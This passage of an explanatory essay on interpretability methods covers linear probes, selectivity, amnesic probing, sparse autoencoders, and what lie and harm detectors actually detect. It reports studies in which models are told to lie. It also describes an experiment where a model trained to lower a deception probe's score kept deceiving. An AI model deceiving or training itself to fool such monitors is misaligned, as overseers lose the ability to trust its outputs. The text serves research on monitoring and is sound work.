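The weights start at (0, 0), so the probe gives each statement a probability of 0.5. Training multiplies each activation by the label minus the probability, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adds up the results. This gives 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1) − 0.5 × (−1, 1) − 0.5 × (−2, −1) = (3, 0). If the step is a third of that, the new weights are (1, 0). The second number gets no weight because it is high for one true statement and one false one. A real probe repeats such steps many times. In the main model that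 Poulis and colleagues study, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

A probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels on a small training set, as with the four film reviews, so researchers score it on held-out examples that weren't used in training. Accuracy is the share of these that it gets right. Many studies instead report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 1.5 and −0.2 and two false ones score 0.1 and −1, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near zero means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores.

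If the probe reaches 0.99 on held-out statements, the researcher might conclude that information about truth is present in the activations, that the model represents truth in a form simple enough to read with a weighted sum, or that the model uses this representation when it answers. The first two can be true even if the third is false. In the film classifier, a probe could read from neuron 3 whether a review mentioned the acting, but setting that neuron to zero didn't change any verdicts. Hu and colleagues describe something similar in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

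The researcher could also be wrong about what the probe detects. It may detect some other property that correlates with truth in the labelled statements.

### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes assigned each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. ELMo's activations also reveal which word they belong to, so a probe might memorise each word's usual tag. Its accuracy would then be poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

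To measure this, Hewitt and Liang made up a control task. They drew a tag at random for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence and "the" a verb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

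| Probe | Real tags (per cent) | Random tags (per cent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On a 1,000-word text, the largest of these probes would get one more real tag right than the linear probe, and 216 more random tags. Its extra capacity therefore goes almost entirely into memorising. Someone who looked only at the real tags would have thought the two probes were equally informative.

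Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer is slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2 per cent against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's probe may be more accurate because that layer makes words easier to identify, not because it represents grammar better.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers, while high selectivity makes memorising an unlikely explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. But randomising the labels breaks their link with the property's correlates as well as with the property. Suppose that every harmful request in a data set begins with "How do I" and no harmless one does. A probe that detects those three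 words will score perfectly on the real labels and no better than chance on shuffled ones, so its selectivity will be very high even though it doesn't detect harm.

Researchers can control for a correlate if they think of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. A probe that relied on position alone would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real ones, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

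Another problem is that success on random tags may not come entirely from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts got 74 per cent of random tags right, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, and the word can be recovered from the activations. The activations therefore contain the information the probe needs, even though the tag is not a feature of the language.

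### Can activations contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, have a more basic objection. They see no reason to prefer a probe that is bad at memorising, since people also learn words by memorising them. In their view, probing is an attempt to measure how much information the activations *R* carry about a property *T*. Information theory has a standard measure of this:

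*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Their best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The activations must therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, and a better probe might find more. So Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however large.

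They then ask what this measurement could tell us about BERT. The model computes its activations from the sentence, and a calculation can lose information about a property of the sentence but can't add any. If *S* is the sentence, this means that

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certainly true, the activations in principle determine the sentence. Then no information is lost either, and the two quantities are equal.

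On this definition, a printed sentence contains as much grammar as BERT's representation of it, so "finding" grammar in BERT is no achievement. Likewise, the characters "37 + 15 = 52" contain enough information to determine whether the equation is correct, since anyone who can add can check it. A network with random weights would contain the same information, as long as it represented different inputs differently. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

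The best reply is that information theory doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. A later layer can't carry out an arbitrarily long calculation on the activations it receives, but it can easily take a weighted sum. A linear probe's success therefore suggests that the network has already put the property into a form that later layers could use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a reasonable aim and suggest that future research should pursue it, but they object that researchers lack a rigorous definition of it. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, since one hidden layer can compute almost any function if it has enough units.

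Their own experiments compared BERT with fastText, a system that gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify the word and also carry information about its context. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less from BERT. Perfect probes could not have produced this result. It means that the information in fastText was easier to extract with real probes and limited data.

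Given the theorem, it is almost trivial that the information is present. A linear probe can still give evidence that the information has a simple form, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

### Information that the network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with 82.8 per cent accuracy in one of these networks, compared with 82.9 per cent in a network trained on both tenses. The researchers got similar results when they held constant whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

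Much of the information came from the word embeddings that the networks started with. These are lists of numbers, one list for each word, that another system had already learned from a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the tense probe's accuracy fell to between 60 and 64 per cent, depending on the network. This was still above chance, and again it hardly mattered whether tense had varied in training.

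They also invented a task that didn't involve tense or word embeddings. The inputs were pairs of strings made from the letters *a* and *b*, and the network had to decide whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random, never as the first letter. The *c* had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers kept less information about it. When a network has spare capacity, nothing in particular makes it discard information that is irrelevant to its task.

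### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a network uses a property by removing it and seeing how the network's behavior changes. They train a linear probe and delete the directions it relies on. In the example about cities, the probe used only the first number, so deleting its direction would change (2, 1) to (0, 1). The same information may lie along several directions, so they train another probe on what remains and repeat this until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs it.

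Elazar and colleagues took BERT's final activations, deleted the directions that the probes used, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the deletion, it was right about 94 per cent of the time. Any deletion might do damage, so they compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
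|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest case is phrase boundaries, which probes found with over 83 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Removing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to word prediction was close to zero.

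Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and their accuracies aren't directly comparable. The probe for names has the highest accuracy, for example, but always giving the most common answer would score 86 per cent. The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 directions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues checked for excessive deletion by giving BERT the property back explicitly and retraining its last step. Word prediction recovered fully for broad parts of speech, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so the procedure must have removed something else as well.

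The finding about phrases also applies to only one point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the end. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than removing random directions did. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports a rerun of the original method that gave somewhat different numbers but the same overall pattern. It recommends newer methods that should remove the property more precisely.

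### What do lie detectors detect?

Linguists mostly agree about which words are nouns, but it is harder to say which of a language model's answers are lies. Researchers usually tell the model to lie and label whatever it answers as deceptive. Kumar (2026) did this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using 1,000 factual questions and four of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 1 and 27 billion weights. On held-out questions, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998.

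But in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie, so it may not have lied. The probes scored almost equally well on these examples. For the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 on the real lies and 0.998 on the correct answers, so the probe was not detecting false answers. Perhaps it detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but Kumar thinks the results favour the simpler explanation that it detected the effect of the instruction. Someone monitoring a model might still want to know that it had been told to lie, though they could usually find out by reading the instructions.

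The same probe failed on other kinds of deception. On the largest model, it scored 0.460 on role-playing scenarios and 0.147 on a set of answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. The second score is far below chance, so whatever the probe detected was more common in the honest answers.

Kumar also told the models to answer in styles such as a pirate's or a robot's. This reduced the probe's average score on the largest model to 0.485. When he added examples in four styles to the training data, a new probe averaged 0.983 on four other styles. Kumar takes this to show that narrow training data caused the failure. But the later test used a different layer, where the original probe already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery seems to come from the choice of layer. Adding styles also can't teach a probe to distinguish lying from being told to lie if the two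 always go together in the labels.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter label, counting a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This would exclude the correct answers in Kumar's data. But a probe could still detect the instruction instead of the lie unless the honest examples include replies to similar instructions.

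Testing a probe on new topics doesn't solve this problem. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on two others. The probe scored a perfect 1.000 in every combination of subjects with a small Qwen model. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned differences in how the honest and false answers are worded or arranged, which could be the same in every subject.

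*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* offers more direct evidence about what transfers. In this October 2026 study, three of five deception probes scored 1.000 on data like their training set, in which the honest and deceptive examples differed in their instructions. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new set of the same kind, where the model's replies were identical and only the instructions differed. On a set of role-playing conversations, where the content of the reply made it deceptive, the best score was 0.706. We would expect this pattern if the probes mainly detected the instructions. Low scores on the role-playing set aren't inevitable, though, since an earlier probe by the research group Apollo scored 0.964 on it with a much larger model. The difference in size may be the reason.

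According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model might represent cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor along different directions. Even a probe for a concept as simple as cats could therefore fail in contexts that researchers didn't think to include in its training data. Deception takes more varied forms, so its contexts are harder to cover.

### The truth about Paris

Labels for truth are easier to check, but other properties correlate with them too. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. They then tested the probes on negative statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC was close to zero, which means the probes nearly always gave false statements higher truth scores than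 true ones.

A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would consistently make this error, because a match makes the ordinary statement true and the negative one false. From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked on both kinds of statement, so the model seems to represent something closer to truth there. If Poulis and colleagues had tested only ordinary statements, they would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers to the early ones.

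In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of truths with Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. This is better evidence for a general representation of truth than transfer from geography to history would be, because fewer other properties correlate with truth across all five.

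The probes mostly failed on two kinds of lying, with scores of around 0.55. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. But a true statement may not be a lie just because someone asked for a false one. If it isn't, the low score in the second case reflects a mistake in the labels rather than in the probes.

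When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data together, it did well everywhere. They conclude that a general direction for truth exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it. But a probe could also do well everywhere by combining separate signals. For example, true and false statements about geography might differ only in the first number of an activation, and honest and flattering answers only in the second.

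| Example | Activation | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False statement | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Honest answer | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Flattering answer | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained on geography will have the weights (1, 0) and will be useless for flattery. A joint probe with the weights (1, 1) gets everything right by adding two separate detectors, although these activations contain no common representation of honesty.

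Ying and colleagues' interventions give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Pushing activations along the directions for particular kinds of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. They suggest that the general direction may not be part of the mechanism that makes the model truthful. Even so, their main warning is sound. A probe's failure to transfer from one kind of truth to another doesn't prove that the model has no representation common to both.

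### Bombs and bread

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap in probes for harmful requests. Each probe, trained on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, classified more than 98 per cent of held-out requests correctly. But none of the probes recognised even half of the harmful requests in two new collections. One probe on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 recognised only 0.4 per cent of the requests in a collection called AdvBench.

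That probe was trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions. AdvBench consists largely of instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify most of it as harmless. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases, without a language model, was 84 to 100 per cent accurate on the original data, so a probe could do well on that data without representing harm.

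To find out whether the probes relied on such patterns, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to break the pattern, the probes correctly classified at least 83 per cent of them as harmless. Vocabulary also affected the results, as the probes misclassified 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

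This is strong evidence that these probes detected correlates of harm. The models may still represent harm itself, because a probe that can get the labels right from wording alone could miss that representation. Harmful and harmless requests with the same wording patterns would have made a better training set and a better test.

### What a probe can refute

A successful probe can refute a claim that information is absent. Suppose a company says that it has removed all trace of job applicants' sex from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the sex of new applicants from those activations, the company is wrong. This is true even if the probe found only a correlate of sex, because the company claimed to have removed anything that predicts sex. But the probe wouldn't prove that the model discriminates, because the model may not use the information.

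A probe's failure on well-chosen data can refute a claim about what the probe detects, as when the early "truth" probes failed on the negative statements and the "harm" probes failed on the bread recipes. Refuting a claim about the network this way is much harder. Elazar and colleagues write that a network can't use a property if a probe does no better than chance at detecting it, but this holds only if the probe could have read the property in whatever form the network stored it.

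A probe may also fail because the researcher looked in the wrong place. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for the correctness of arithmetic worked only in later layers than probes for simple facts, so someone who tested only an early layer might have concluded that the model couldn't tell right sums from wrong ones. There may also be too little data, or the property may have a form that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't detect. *Refit the Probe* tested this last possibility by trying a probe with a hidden layer where the linear one had done badly. In one case the linear probe scored 0.560 and the larger one only 0.525. This makes a more complicated representation less likely, but another probe might still have found one.

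Training can also make a probe fail. Kumar describes an experiment in which Gupta and Jenner trained a model to keep a deception probe's score low. The score fell to chance, but the model's outputs remained deceptive. According to Kumar, nobody had yet tested whether a new probe, trained on the altered activations, could detect the deception.

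## Do methods that learn their own features escape the problem?

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a concept, such as harm or honesty, and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations, so it might find concepts that the network uses but no researcher has thought of.

The most ambitious hope was that autoencoders would find the definitive list of a network's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. It would be unique (the only correct list), complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (made of features that do not divide into simpler ones).

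### How an autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. The input is an activation *x* from the network under study. An encoder first computes an output for each hidden unit:

*f* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

Each unit works like a neuron in the film classifier, except that it also adds a constant to its total. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

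*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Each unit has its own direction, a column of *W*₂. The decoder multiplies each direction by its unit's output, then adds the results and a constant. The directions make up the dictionary, and we call each unit with its direction an entry. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the layer.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over many activations:

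loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between *x* and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the units' outputs multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. The penalty pushes most outputs to zero. Researchers often fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the outputs smaller. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest outputs, where the researcher chooses *k*.

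The two neurons that represented poetry, dice, snow, bridges and owls illustrate the penalty. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly the right five directions. A poem about snow produces the activation (0.19, 0.59), which the decoder can rebuild in at least two ways.

| Active entries | Rebuilt activation | Error | Sum of outputs | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry 1, snow 1 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
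| Dice 0.62 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the wrong one has the lower loss. Such an exact coincidence is much less likely in a layer with thousands of numbers. Still, the loss doesn't depend on whether the poem mentions dice. It favours the description with less activity, which is a good guide only if few features really are active at once.

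The method still depends on the researcher's hypotheses. It assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at a time, and the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate an entry and chooses words to describe what they have in common, as with neurons.

### Two curves or one double curve?

Liv Gorton used autoencoders to find extra curve detectors in InceptionV1 that fill gaps between the known curve neurons. Gorton tested these detectors on drawn curves, as Cammarata's team had done with the neurons. The results are good evidence for the method because researchers already knew about the gaps, and the detectors could have failed to respond to the drawings.

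*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also shows how a researcher's expectations can enter the analysis. One neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the entry for both orientations was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, that entry weakened and the single-orientation entries grew stronger.

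Gorton may well be right, but the experiment doesn't show which penalty gives the network's own features. Someone who thought double curves were useful to the network could have preferred the weakest penalty. Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it offers examples instead of a systematic test.

### Good scores from a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the randomized networks and had a language model describe a sample of 100 entries from each.

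Each description's score measured how well a language model could use it to tell whether the marked words in a passage had activated the entry. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar. Among the smallest models, the trained version had an advantage.

The test doesn't give high scores to everything. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual list of numbers with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random network, "horn" enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random weights mix up that list but keep it distinct from other words' lists. An autoencoder can therefore have an entry that is active on "horn". The description "the word 'horn'" is then correct, but it describes the text,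 not anything the network learned.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the words that activated each entry, which is zero for an entry that responds to a single word and two bits for one that responds equally to four. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as we would expect if entries there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it generally stayed low.

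Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained networks, not that autoencoders find nothing. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random, another fixed the encoder's weights, and a third let the directions change a little during training. If the usual tests detect real features, these versions should do much worse on them than a normal autoencoder.

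| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, though the third version is less random than it sounds. Training could change its directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could come from training.

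Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder found almost none of them. One of the three recovered only 3 features, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

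But the researchers had set TopK to keep 20 entries, the true average, and nobody knows that number for a real network. When they made some features much more common than others, as is realistic for language, TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other autoencoders 7 to 9 per cent. The autoencoders mostly found the common features, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a model's rare but dangerous behaviour.

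### Einstein, scientist and German

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six entries can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine can have a separate entry for each combination. If the directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum has length 1.41. A single "blue square" entry can therefore output 1.41, while separate "blue" and "square" entries would output 1 each, for a total of 2. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations because their total output is lower, even though the network has only six features.

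Leask and colleagues found signs that this happens in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, to see whether those directions were combinations of something simpler. The entry for Albert Einstein divided into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of such parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the division is far from exact.

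Small dictionaries avoid some of these combinations but miss some features. A dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for "make sure", but a dictionary with 768 had nothing similar and rebuilt activations much less accurately on texts where the "make sure" entry was active. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of atomic features, and that the choice of size is subjective. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, which means that the chosen size isn't a fact about the model.

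### Ninety-six dictionaries

Even with the size fixed, the result depends partly on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They checked how often each entry had a counterpart in the other dictionaries, meaning one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

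About 52 per cent of entries were stable, with a counterpart in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries. Another 10 per cent were unstable, with a counterpart in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

Removing the stable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries also tended to have shallower descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries.

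An unstable entry may still reflect something real about the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries in different dictionaries occupy largely the same region of activation space but divide it differently. The table below gives the cosine similarities for an invented case with three entries from each of two runs.

| | Run 2: (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) | Run 2: (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | Run 2: (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |
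|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Run 1: (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Run 1: (0, 0, 1) | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

None of the similarities reaches 0.7, so by this rule the two runs share no entries. Yet both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space, and neither is more correct. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable entry in a real model.

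When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries were stable, although descriptions of the entries could still score well. Stability is therefore a useful check, but a stable entry can still be wrong. If the penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it will probably do so in all 96 runs. Stability also depends on the penalty. With the penalty in the loss above, 81 per cent of entries were stable, but the autoencoder explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

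### Curves in pieces

Critics also question the assumption that features are directions. The network that learned modular addition placed numbers around a circle. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from May 2026, lists many other curved structures. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in loops, and the years of history along a smooth curve.

Suppose a network places the twelve months around a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder could describe all of them with four shared entries that point right, up, left and down. January, at (1, 0), would need an output of 1 from one entry. February, at (0.87, 0.5), would need two entries with a total output of 1.37. If each month had its own entry, it would need only a single output of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours twelve separate entries, if the dictionary has room for them. Their labels would be correct,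 but they wouldn't show that the network places December next to January.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls the twelve-entry solution shattering and the four-entry solution compact capture. In experiments with artificial data, Goodfire's researchers found both, and an intermediate pattern they call dilution, in which each entry covers part of the curve and overlaps with others. They see dilution in real networks. In one network, an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of a temperature curve, and an entry for extreme heat covers the other.

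Goodfire's most striking example is a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "wire" is near the other, and "car" is between them. Goodfire lists 23 autoencoder entries that help to rebuild the curve. Their labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about the names of parties in legal opinions, but none mentions rhyme. People also supplied the label "rhyme" when they looked at the curve, so it needs testing too.

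Goodfire tested a curve by intervention in a much simpler model, which predicts images of a car on a hilly track. The model's activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped. In this model, the curve affected the predictions and wasn't just a pattern that an observer noticed.

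Curved structures may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, the paper behind the second post, that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of directions. Goodfire still considers autoencoders valuable. Its researchers recover curves by grouping entries that tend to be active together, and they are developing methods for finding such shapes directly. In a later post, Goodfire says that if we know how a model's representations are structured, we can choose the best method to disentangle them. But then the researcher needs a hypothesis about the structure before choosing a method.

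### Autoencoders against plain probes

If autoencoders find the concepts that a network really uses, a probe trained on their entries should work well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 labelled datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The tasks included telling whether a headline had been on the front page and whether a sentence was grammatical. For each task, they picked up to 128 entries whose activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on those entries alone. They compared the results with those of ordinary methods that used the original activations.

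They expected the entries to help most when the data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn a coincidence. So they also tried very small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples that differed from the training data. On average, the autoencoder probes brought no improvement in any of these conditions.

The results depended heavily on how strong the ordinary probes were. Autoencoder probes beat them on 2.2 per cent of data sets when both could use only the last token. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7 per cent once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than the team's earlier ones.

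An entry's label can be broader than what the entry detects. In a probing task to detect the phrase "living room" in a text, one entry labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, it scored 0.64. The entry responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly for this reason, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

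One of the DeepMind researchers argued that a complete and precise list of the model's concepts should have done better than this. The researcher Sam Marks disagreed, saying that even with a perfect list, a probe limited to a few entries might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiments tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A DeepMind researcher replied that a result slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

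Another commenter pointed out that the test starts from a human concept, which is what autoencoders were supposed to avoid. The commenter imagined a general whose foreign recruits have a slightly different idea of honour. Learning their idea would help the general predict what they will do, but not judge whether they are honourable by his own. If a model's concept of harm differs from ours in the same way, an autoencoder that found the model's concept exactly could still do worse than a probe trained on our labels. The commenter suggested testing whether the entries predict the model's later behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of the original hope.

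Marks's favourite use of autoencoders depends on people's judgement after training. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed its dependence on gender by reading the labels of the entries and switching off those related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but thinks the approach could still matter where no such shortcut exists. He regards autoencoders as a sophisticated way of grouping activations, and says people who hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model should be disappointed.

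### Turning activations into words

Some methods translate an activation directly into words, without a dictionary. The simplest, the logit lens, takes an activation from an earlier layer of a language model and applies the model's last step to it, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers also train language models to take an activation as input and answer questions about it in ordinary sentences.

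These methods avoid the sparsity penalty, but they assume that words can express what the activation represents. For example, the clock-face network works with angles, and a point on the rhyme curve between "door" and "car" has no name. The logit lens might list words near that point, but the reader would have to notice that they rhyme. These methods would still produce words if a model used what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an alien concept. A model that writes whole sentences might also guess from the general topic, so its answers need the same comparison with a random network that Heap and colleagues used for autoencoders.

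### Hypotheses as settings

A researcher using a sparse autoencoder doesn't have to choose which concept to look for, but the training objective and the choice of dictionary still contain other hypotheses. Anyone can look up the

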